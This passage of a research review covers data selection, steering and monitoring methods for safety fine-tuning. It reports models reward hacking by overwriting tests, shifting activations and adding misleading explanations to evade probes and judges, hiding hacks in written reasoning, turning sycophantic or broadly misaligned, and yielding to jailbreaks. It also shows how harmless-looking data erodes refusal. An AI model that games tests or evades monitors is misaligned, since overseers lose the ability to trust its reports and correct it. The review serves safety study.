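where h is the activation vector at the end of the answer and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The final score is

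gap(x) = R(x, reference refusal) − R(x, model's own answer)

Suppose the reference refusal scores 0.30. If the model's own answer scores −0.20, the gap is 0.50. If the model already refuses and scores 0.25, the gap is only 0.05. DataRx selects the prompts with the largest gaps, so it picks clear failures over narrow ones.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used it to protect models during ordinary fine-tuning on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, from one of two public safety datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. These are the average attack success rates afterwards:

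| Safety examples added | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by type of harm | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, refusals balanced by type of harm | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

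The paper's headline result, a fall from 59.2% to 13.7% in Llama3, exaggerates the value of the ranking. Random examples from BeaverTails made the model much less safe than no safety data at all, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute to noisy examples. DataRx considers only harmful requests paired with refusals, whereas random selection has no such filter. The balanced method, which also keeps only refusals, achieved about two-thirds of the improvement. With Aegis, DataRx beat the balanced method by only 1 to 3 points.

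Better evidence for the ranking comes from a version that scored only the reference refusal and ignored the model's own answer. It did worse than DataRx in all six combinations of model and dataset. In Llama3 with Aegis, the attack success rate was 3.4% with this version and 0.7% with the full method. Safer models generally also refused more of the harmless requests.

### Finding the examples that would fix a failure

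The gap shows how badly a model handles a prompt, but not which other examples would teach it to do better. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a few target examples and uses gradients to estimate which training data in a large collection would reduce the loss on them.

Let the target be a failure prompt f paired with the refusal the model should have given, and let z be a candidate training example. One step of ordinary training on z changes the weights by −η∇L(z), where L(z) is the loss on z and η is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in the loss on f is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, so

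drop in L(f) ≈ η × [ ∇L(z) · ∇L(f) ]

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z also reduces the loss on f. If they are at right angles, it has almost no effect on f, and if they point in opposite directions, it makes the failure worse.

Consider a model with only two weights and a failure prompt whose gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. There are three candidates:

| Candidate | Gradient | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine similarity |
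|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1.00 |
| B | (6, 0) | 18 | 0.60 |
| C | (−4, −3) | −24 | −0.96 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, one step on A should reduce the loss on the failure by 0.05 and one step on B by 0.18, while a step on C should raise it by 0.24. The dot product therefore selects B. LESS selects A because it uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the gradients. Xia and colleagues chose cosine similarity because the loss is an average over the tokens of a response, which tends to give longer responses smaller gradients. As a result, the dot product favours short responses regardless of their content, and selecting data with it produced markedly worse models.

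LESS also allows for the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each update using averages of earlier gradients. LESS therefore compares the target's gradient with the update Adam would make. To obtain those averages, it first trains the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the data and saves a copy after each epoch. The influence of z on f is

influence(z, f) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos( ∇L(f), Adam update for z )

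where the sum runs over the saved copies and ηᵢ is the average learning rate in each epoch. To save memory, LESS trains with LoRA and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients.

When the targets fall into several groups, LESS scores each candidate against every group and keeps the highest score, so an example can qualify by helping with just one kind of failure. It then selects the top 5%. In tests on general knowledge, reasoning and questions in several languages, training on this 5% often worked better than training on all of the roughly 270,000 examples.

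### Influence functions

LESS adds up the effects of single training steps. An influence function instead estimates how the finished model would differ if one example had counted slightly more throughout training. *IF-CPS* (2026), which uses the idea to trace safety violations in control systems, gives the standard form:

influence(z, f) = −∇L(f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, a small change to the weights raises the loss on the other training examples, so a single example cannot move the weights far. A negative value means that giving z more weight would reduce the loss on f, which is the opposite of the sign convention in LESS.

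Suppose the curvature in the two-weight model is 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the first part of each gradient by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The influence is −(3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.8) = −3.38 for A, −1.8 for B, and +13.2 for C. The influence function therefore selects A even without cosine similarity, because B changes only the first weight, whose higher curvature limits how far it can move.

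The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it. Because methods based on the full set of weights scale poorly, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses gradients of the model's internal representations to trace unwanted outputs to training data.

LESS and influence functions are both local approximations that assume small changes. At a learning rate of 1, the dot product predicts that one step on B will reduce the loss by 18, which is impossible if the loss is 3, since it cannot fall below zero. Both methods also score each example separately, so two near-identical refusals can both score highly, although the second adds little once the model has learned from the first.

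### Do influence scores select better data?

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, sorted candidate examples into ten bands by their distance from the target examples and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band. Distance measured with LESS gradients predicted the loss on the targets, which rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. Two measures that require less compute showed no reliable pattern.

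A lower loss did not always lead to better performance. On four of the five tasks, training on the nearest band chosen by an ordinary text-embedding model gave a higher test score than training on the nearest band chosen by LESS, even though the loss on the targets was higher. Random selection often matched popular selection methods, especially with larger training sets. The same problem could arise in safety training, where a refusal might become more probable but still not be the response the model gives.

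In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared methods for training data attribution, including LESS. In one test, they selected data to train Llama3-8B for three separate tasks. LESS gave an accuracy of 60.0% on general knowledge, 59.5% on school mathematics and 64.2% on difficult reasoning problems. Random selection averaged 60.2%, 59.6% and 65.6%, with about an eleventh of the computation. A simpler method that compares the model's activations on each example scored 62.4%, 59.6% and 66.9%. None of these tasks involved safety, but the results give little reason to expect that LESS would select better refusals than a simpler method.

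### Harmless-looking examples that weaken safety

Candidate C in the two-weight example would make the failure worse, so a developer would want to remove it. Training examples that do this can look harmless. In 2024, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had refused all their harmful test requests, on 100 examples from Alpaca. When the examples were chosen at random, the attack success rate was 13.0%. When they were the 100 whose activations were most similar to those of harmful examples, it was 71.0%, slightly higher than the 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples.

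Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics problems. Rewriting the responses of 100 random examples as lists raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. He and colleagues suggest that such examples teach the model to begin its responses with something like "1." instead of the usual opening of a refusal. This may also help explain why training on school mathematics reversed most of SN-Tune's gains.

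They also ranked examples by their gradients:

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Here g(z) is the normalised gradient of example z, and the other two are average gradients for the same harmful requests, one with harmful answers and one with safe answers. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples led to an attack success rate of 66.5%, compared with 3.8% for the 100 lowest-scoring. Without the second term, the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than the highest-scoring ones, so similarity to harmful data was not enough to rank the examples correctly.

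Removing damaging examples can also remove useful ones. On school mathematics data, training on the 100 lowest-scoring examples gave an attack success rate of 19.4%, compared with 41.0% for random examples. But accuracy rose from 18.4% to only 19.2%, while random examples raised it to 21.0%. This difference in accuracy is small relative to the variation between runs, but it suggests that models may learn less mathematics from safer data.

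### Removing tokens instead of examples

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, try to keep the useful part of a damaging example. Their method, TOSS, fine-tunes two copies of the model, one on harmful answers and one on good answers to ordinary tasks. It then scores every token of every response in the new training data:

score(token) = log p_harm(token) − log p_useful(token)

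A token's score is the log of the probability the harmful copy gives it divided by the probability the useful copy gives it. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05, the score is log(0.5 / 0.05), or about 2.3. TOSS ignores the highest-scoring 10% of tokens when it calculates the training loss, although the model still reads them as context. Ignoring the first five tokens of every response also made the model safer but damaged performance on ordinary tasks.

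The main test used 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data. For Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o chose the TOSS model's answers 87.5% of the time on harmful instructions and 68.4% of the time on ordinary ones. For SEAL, which discards whole examples, the figures were 68.8% and 57.4%.

This comparison puts SEAL at a disadvantage. About 20% of the examples were harmful, but every method could discard only 10% of the data, so SEAL had to keep at least half of the harmful examples. The win rates also don't show how many harmful answers remained. Ignoring random tokens should do little for safety, but it produced a win rate of 65.0% on harmful instructions, so training or judging may be noisy.

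### Can attribution find unsafe training data?

Jiao and colleagues tested this by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe responses to toxic prompts, as real safety data would. The score is again the area under the precision-recall curve, here from 0 to 1, and random ranking would score about 0.01:

| Method | Ordinary harmless data | With safe refusals added |
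|---|---|---|
| LESS, on Llama3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Similarity of activations, on Llama3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

LESS and activation comparison often flagged safe refusals as unsafe examples, probably because the two kinds of example discuss the same subjects in a similar style. A developer who used either method to clean a safety dataset could delete the refusals that protect the model. The classifiers rarely made this error. Attribution can still be useful, since removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most harmful and retraining made a model safer.

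Classifiers detect harmful content, so they miss harmless examples such as lists of party ideas or unit conversions, even if training on many of them weakens refusal. Research in 2026 also showed that data that passes safety screening can still make a model misaligned. Developers therefore have to test the trained model as well as screen the data.

### Failures that nobody has found

Rankings by severity, frequency, margin or influence can include only failures that someone has collected. If a red team never tries requests in Bengali, a weakness in Bengali has a recorded frequency of zero and no gradient to compare with. Sparse autoencoder features can point to subjects missing from a dataset, and a red team could then test those subjects.

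Shah and colleagues recommend separating the red team from the developers of the safety training, so they are less likely to share blind spots. They also suggest giving the red team advantages that an outside attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences. Withholding some tests can serve a similar purpose. Anthropic had its model Claude search for ways to fix ten alignment failures in other models and withheld some of the evaluations during the search. The best methods also worked on the withheld evaluations, which is evidence that Claude had not merely fitted its fixes to the tests it could see. But a withheld test can only detect failures that its designers thought to include.

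## Can a known feature limit what training teaches?

The methods so far use a finding to decide which weights may change or which examples to train on. In a third approach, the developer leaves those choices alone and adds or removes a direction in the model's activations during training only. The aim is to let the model learn the useful part of a dataset without picking up an unwanted trait, such as hallucination or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

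### Adding a trait so that less of it remains

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025, in their work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. To keep a model from becoming sycophantic, a developer adds the sycophancy vector to its activations throughout fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

Adding a sycophancy vector to a finished model makes it more sycophantic. Adding it during training can have the opposite effect. The vector makes any flattering answers in the data more probable, so the weights change less to fit them. In a simple choice between two continuations, the pull towards the one in the data is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. If the vector raises p from 0.2 to 0.7, the pull falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

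Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, work through a simplified case with one direction. Let a be the model's own activity along the direction, a₀ its value before training, a† the value that would fit the data best, and β the amount added from outside. Training then minimises

(w/2)(a + β − a†)² + (ρ/2)(a − a₀)²

where w is the pressure to fit the data and ρ the resistance to change. The solution is

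a = ( w(a† − β) + ρa₀ ) / (w + ρ)

Suppose a₀ is 0, a† is 8, w is 3 and ρ is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the model at 24/4 = 6. With β = 4, it ends at 12/4 = 3 and stays there when the outside contribution is removed. With β = −4, it ends at 9 because the weights have had to offset the opposing contribution. A real network has many layers after the one that receives the vector, so this calculation explains the effect but does not guarantee it.

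In the original experiments, preventative steering suppressed unwanted traits on data that would normally produce them, and largely preserved MMLU scores. Chen and Arditi (2025) then tested it on a more ordinary task in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, which can also make a model hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Preventative steering kept hallucination at its original level with 79% accuracy, while subtracting the vector from the finished model did so with only 37%. The 14-point loss from preventative steering amounts to about 140 of the 1,000 facts, though Chen and Arditi call its side effects minor.

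### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the reverse. It removes the unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. For a concept with direction v, of length 1, the change is

new h = h − (h · v) v

If the activation h is (3, 4) and the feature direction v is (1, 0), removing the component along v leaves (0, 4). The removal applies both when the model computes its output and when the algorithm computes the gradient. Stronger activity along v therefore can't reduce the loss, so training has to fit the data in some other way.

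That other way might also produce the same trait. Coalson and Hong remove the refusal direction during training so that the model will learn another way to refuse, and the model can't fit their training examples without refusing. But a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, so blocking the general concept may be enough in that case. CAFT seems more likely to fail when the training answers display the unwanted trait.

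*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared preventative steering and CAFT in nine setups, each with data that taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted trait was recommending dangerous sports. On average, preventative steering gave one of the best trade-offs among the existing methods, and CAFT did less well. This ranking is tentative because the results varied so much between setups.

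One alternative to preventative steering replaces the steering vector with a LoRA trained only on the unwanted trait. This LoRA stays attached, with its weights frozen, while a second LoRA learns the task. The developer then discards the first LoRA. One version of this method kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering did and suppressed more of the unwanted one.

Riché and colleagues' findings on a related method, inoculation prompting, also give a reason to test such models widely. In this method, the developer instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then removes the instruction. The trait seems to disappear, but prompts that resemble the instruction, or even negate it, can bring it back.

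### Side effects on refusal

Chen and Arditi measured traits and general knowledge, but not refusal. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourage hallucination or sycophancy, and measured traits, general knowledge and refusal. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering they tried. Without steering, the fine-tuned models showed the trait at 89–100%.

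| Trait | Model | HarmBench attack success rate | Trait with strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

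The hallucination vector improved refusal far more than it reduced hallucination. Tang and colleagues point out that the hallucination data had apparently destroyed much of the models' refusal, so steering may mostly have limited that damage. They did not test random vectors, and any disturbance of similar size might have had the same effect.

For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench rate ended where it started, but compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Every figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise. The drops of 39 to 85 points with the hallucination vector are much less likely to be due to chance.

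The hallucination result also looks worse than that of Chen and Arditi, who returned the trait to its original level. They steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered one, and their data taught true facts instead of encouraging false answers.

### Compensatory feature injection

Wang, Zou and Wu did include random directions. Their method, compensatory feature injection, is preventative steering with a direction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They applied it to three Qwen3.5 base models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters:

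1. Prompt the model to give a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of 1,750 requests in which agreement conflicts with good judgement. The requests fall into seven groups, including bad plans, false premises and harmful requests.
2. Using 1,400 of these pairs, find the SAE feature whose activity is higher in the sycophantic answers by the largest average amount.
3. Check that the feature affects behaviour. In the 2B model, adding it made 88% of independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it made 57% of sycophantic answers independent.
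4. Fine-tune all the weights on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, adding β times the feature's direction wherever the model predicts a token of the answer.
5. Stop adding the direction and test the model.

For comparison, they trained on the same data with nothing added, and again with each of three randomly chosen SAE features.

At a strength of 5, the 35B model gave sycophantic answers to 131 of 400 test requests, 62.0% fewer than the 345 after ordinary fine-tuning. Modest negative strengths made all three models more sycophantic, as the compensation account predicts.

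Comparing the chosen feature with random ones tests how specific the effect is. Averaged over strengths of 1, 2 and 5, switching the chosen feature from negative to positive lowered the sycophancy rate by 41.0 points in the 35B model. The same switch with random features changed the rate by 6 to 15 points, up or down. In the 9B model, the chosen feature's effect was only 6.5 points, but the random features had almost none. At higher strengths, random features in the 35B model sometimes reduced sycophancy at least as much as the chosen one, so a large reduction alone is weak evidence that the feature was the right one.

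The researchers had hoped that a less sycophantic model would also refuse more harmful requests, and they tested this on 296 requests from SORRY-Bench. In the 35B model at strength 5, refusals rose from 237 to 242 (2.1%), and random features could match or exceed the gains from the chosen one. In the 2B model, the sycophancy rate fell by 43 points, but the refusal rate also fell, by 7.1 points.

This is surprising, because harmful requests were among the conflicts used to find the feature. Perhaps the models complied for reasons other than a tendency to please, such as failing to recognise the harm, which the experiment did not measure. The researchers could infer almost nothing about refusal from the large and lasting change in the targeted trait, so any claim that such training makes a model safer needs to be tested separately on harmful requests.

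### Refusal under pressure

Wang, Zou and Wu then repeated the 296 requests with an added appeal. One asked the model not to disappoint the user, for example, and all demanded a direct answer. These are the refusal rates:

| Model and request | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, direct | 41.9% | 41.9% | 75.7% |
| 2B, under pressure | 65.2% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
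| 9B, direct | 87.2% | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| 9B, under pressure | 90.9% | 65.5% | 80.1% |
| 35B, direct | 88.9% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| 35B, under pressure | 91.9% | 64.2% | 90.5% |

Training on sycophantic answers reduced the 35B model's refusals under pressure from 272 to 190. With the injection, the model refused 268 times, 41.1% more than without it. The injection therefore mainly prevented damage, and refusal in the two larger models remained below its level before fine-tuning. The 268 refusals came from a model trained at a strength of 30, which was separate from the one whose sycophancy fell by 62.0%.

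Before fine-tuning, all three models refused more often with the appeals than without them, possibly because a demand not to refuse makes a request seem harmful. The appeals weakened refusal in the two larger models only after sycophancy training.

The main weakness is that the pressure test didn't include random directions as a control. Wang, Zou and Wu did test models trained with negative injection, which stayed close to ordinary fine-tuning. But they used strengths of only 0.5 to 3 for those models, compared with 10 to 80 for positive injection. The 2B result is also unstable. Direct refusal fell by 7.1 points at a strength of 5 and rose by 33.8 at a strength of 10, and the compensation account doesn't explain this reversal. The recovery under pressure is large enough to be worth following up, but it could come from any strong disturbance during training.

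### A feature for a toxic persona

A feature can be closely tied to a safety problem without playing any part in fixing it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) studies emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect car advice, makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained on incorrect car advice, suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

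"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compared the activity of 2.1 million SAE features on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning that made GPT-4o misaligned. The researchers then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

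Their explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits. This would also explain how preventative steering could work here. If an added vector supplies the character during training, fitting the bad advice requires less change to the weights.

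A simpler repair was to fine-tune the model on correct examples. After 6,000 examples of insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training equally long on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. By the end of the full repair, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level.

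The toxic-persona feature had no role in choosing these examples. The repair is therefore evidence that a little good data can reverse this problem, but not that looking inside the model helps choose the data.

The feature was more useful as a warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although behavioural tests found no misalignment at that level. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

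### When the detector becomes the target

A developer with a warning signal like this could penalise the model during training whenever the feature is active. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that nobody should ever do this, because the model may learn to evade the detector, and the developer could then no longer use it to notice misbehaviour.

The danger depends on how the detector is used in training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared penalising the answers a probe flags with dropping them from the training data. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems where the model could overwrite the tests meant to check its code. Exploiting a flaw like this for a high score is called reward hacking. They ran each version ten times.

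With a penalty, most runs still ended in reward hacking. At first the model wrote hacks that the probe already missed. Later its activations changed as well, so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues measured this as

drift = probe score on the trained model's activations − probe score on the original model's activations

The drift averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gupta and Jenner (2025) had earlier found that models shift their activations when a probe supplies most of the reward. The newer result shows that an ordinary penalty alongside other rewards can be enough to cause this shift.

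Dropping the flagged answers caused no drift. A dropped answer contributes nothing to the update, so training never directly rewards a lower probe score. But reward hacking continued, because hacks that the probe missed stayed in the data and still earned a high reward.

Dropping flagged answers worked better in a second setting, where the model answered medical questions and could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. With a lower threshold for flagging and easier questions, it reduced sycophancy by 22.4 points compared with no monitoring, but lowered performance by 1.2 points. In a third setting, where the model wrote biographies, it reduced hallucination by only 9 points. The probe in that setting caught 68% of the bad answers in its own training data but about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

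Methods such as LIS and DataRx use the detector to choose examples before training starts, so the model cannot adapt to the choice while it learns. If a developer repeats the selection after every round, some of the pressure to evade the detector returns, because the failures that survive will tend to be those the detector misses.

Another option is to run the probe on the original model instead of the one in training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a system that does this and rewards a model for correcting or retracting its own false statements. Changes in the trained model's activations cannot directly cause errors in the probe's output, although changes in the model's text still can. Most of the fall in hallucination came from the corrections and retractions, and a smaller part from the model making fewer false statements to begin with.

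A model can learn to exploit a detector's errors during training even if the detector was highly accurate beforehand. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors. These worked at least as well as real probes and judge models of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors contain no pattern for the model to exploit. Stronger penalties reduced reward hacking but also tended to increase drift. With the strongest penalty, 40% of runs ended up giving only incorrect answers.

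Keeping a second detector out of training offers limited protection, because a model that learns to evade one detector can also become harder for others to catch. When the model learned to evade the judge model used in its training, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30–34%. The model had learned to add explanations and printed test results that made its hacks look innocent, and these evidently misled the other judges too.

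The compensation account suggests similar caution about preventative steering. This method may leave the model with less activity along the direction the developer added, even though it doesn't reward low readings on a detector. A low reading on that direction after training would then be poor evidence that the trait has gone. Wang, Zou and Wu avoided this problem by judging the model's answers instead.

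### Training on the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. This reasoning can fail as a detector in the same way that activations can. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that penalising reward hacking visible in the reasoning could improve a model under light optimisation. Under heavier optimisation, models learned to hide their intent and kept hacking. Later results have been mixed, according to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*.

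Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training acted directly on the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

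Developers can also train against a model's reasoning by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes such incidents and warns that if developers use the affected model's reasoning to start training a later model, the later model could inherit some of the concealment.

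## Do the gains hold against attacks the training did not include?

A model can refuse every kind of attack included in its safety training and still comply with a kind that was not included. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called one cause of this problem "mismatched generalisation". A model gains its abilities from an enormous and varied body of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, which may never involve some of those abilities, such as reading encoded text. If a harmful request arrives in a form the model understands but has not learned to refuse, the model may answer it.

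Wei and colleagues also described competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its safety training. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts tested on models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Those models are long out of date, but the argument about mismatched generalisation still applies. A more capable model can decode more kinds of disguised request, so its safety training has more to cover.

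Targeted fine-tuning is especially prone to this problem because it often uses few examples. If the requests in those examples are all disguised in the same way, the model may learn to refuse anything with that disguise. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this as overfitting to patterns in the training data, and proposes that attacks a model resists one at a time may succeed in combination. If the examples are all direct requests, the model may not recognize disguised ones. LIS's correction for prompt length helps keep both direct and disguised requests in the training set.

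### Detectors that learn phrasing

A search for safety neurons can overfit too. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of seven models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were right at least 98% of the time on new prompts from the same datasets. On harmful requests from two other collections, accuracy fell to 0–31% on one and 0.4–43% on the other, so the probes labelled most of these requests harmless.

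The researchers tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these questions as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the questions, the probes correctly classified 83–100% as harmless. The probes also flagged 40–80% of the harmless XSTest questions that contain alarming words.

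The probes could separate harmful from harmless training prompts by phrasing alone, because the harmless ones came from general instruction collections. NeST's search compares harmful requests with reasoning questions, so it may also select some neurons that respond only to plainly worded harmful requests.

More varied data can reduce the problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, leaving out one at a time for testing. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that this lowered the classifiers' AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, by 8 to 16 points compared with ordinary testing. The loss is serious, though much smaller than the collapse that Wang and colleagues found. However, the measures differ, since AUC does not depend on where the classifier draws the line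 between harmful and harmless.

David and Fomin improved their probes by following each prompt with a short instruction asking the model to classify that prompt. This raised the AUC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points. The arbitrary labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement did not come from naming the thing to detect. David and Fomin did not use the probes to select neurons.

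Neurons can also matter more for one family of attacks than for another. *NeuroBreak* (2025) presents a visual tool for studying jailbreaks. In a case study on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a security expert switched off safety neurons associated with an attack that puts a template in front of the request. The model lost much more of its resistance to two other template attacks than to an attack that rewrites the request. A search that uses only template attacks might therefore miss neurons that matter for resisting rewritten requests.

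Even so, a neuron that at first reacts only to plainly worded requests might start reacting to disguised ones during training. Researchers can find out only by testing the trained model.

### NeST and its rivals on 1,000 held-out jailbreaks

Behrouzi and colleagues tested this on ten text-only models. NeST, full fine-tuning and LoRA used the same training data, and the harmful half of it contained only direct requests. The 1,000 test prompts were jailbreaks using techniques such as role-play, obfuscation and indirect instructions. An attack counted as successful if Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, rated the answer unsafe and the answer contained no explicit refusal.

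The comparison includes Circuit Breaker, the published method for circuit breaking, in two versions. One used its developers' original data, and the other added prompts from WildJailbreak. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

| Model | Untrained | Full fine-tuning | NeST | LoRA | SN-Tune | Circuit Breaker, original data | Circuit Breaker, added data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
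| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 23.6 | 48.1 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 19.2 | 67.6 | 38.2 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 58.6 | 20.1 | 65.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 34.2 | 24.6 | 44.5 |
| Phi-4 | 25.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 17.8 | 56.1 | 23.6 | 68.2 |
| Gemma-2B | 22.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 37.3 | 8.6 | 39.7 |
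| Gemma-7B | 34.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 44.7 | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 82.2 | 32.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 64.1 | 27.1 | 72.1 |

Behrouzi and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 jailbreaks from another collection, JailBreakV-28k, and with another judge, Llama Guard. The averages for the ten models were:

| Method | Main test | JailBreakV-28k | Llama Guard as judge |
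|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.5% | 38.7% | 17.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| NeST | 1.1% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| LoRA | 7.6% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| SN-Tune | 50.4% | 33.2% | 11.2% |
| Circuit Breaker, original data | 27.1% | 28.1% | 14.1% |
| Circuit Breaker, added data | 61.9% | 53.1% | 26.0% |

Training on direct requests can evidently make a model refuse disguised ones. This does not require NeST, since full fine-tuning did slightly better on average in all three tests. LoRA might have come closer with a higher rank, but Behrouzi and colleagues used rank 1 to keep the number of trained parameters small. Addition by Subtraction also trained without jailbreaks and reduced jailbreak success by 38–68%.

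The jailbreaks in the main test and the harmful requests used in training both come from WildJailbreak. The test prompts are not in the training data, but they probably resemble it in subject and perhaps in phrasing, so the result on JailBreakV-28k is more convincing. NeST also lowered the average attack success rate from 55.3% to 1.1% on four models that accept images, across typed prompts and prompts shown as pictures.

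These results are still surprisingly good. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, 57.5% of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks worked on Llama-2-7B after it was trained on direct prompts. Behrouzi and colleagues got the rate down to about 1% with either full fine-tuning or NeST, but their models had already had safety training, which may account for much of the difference.

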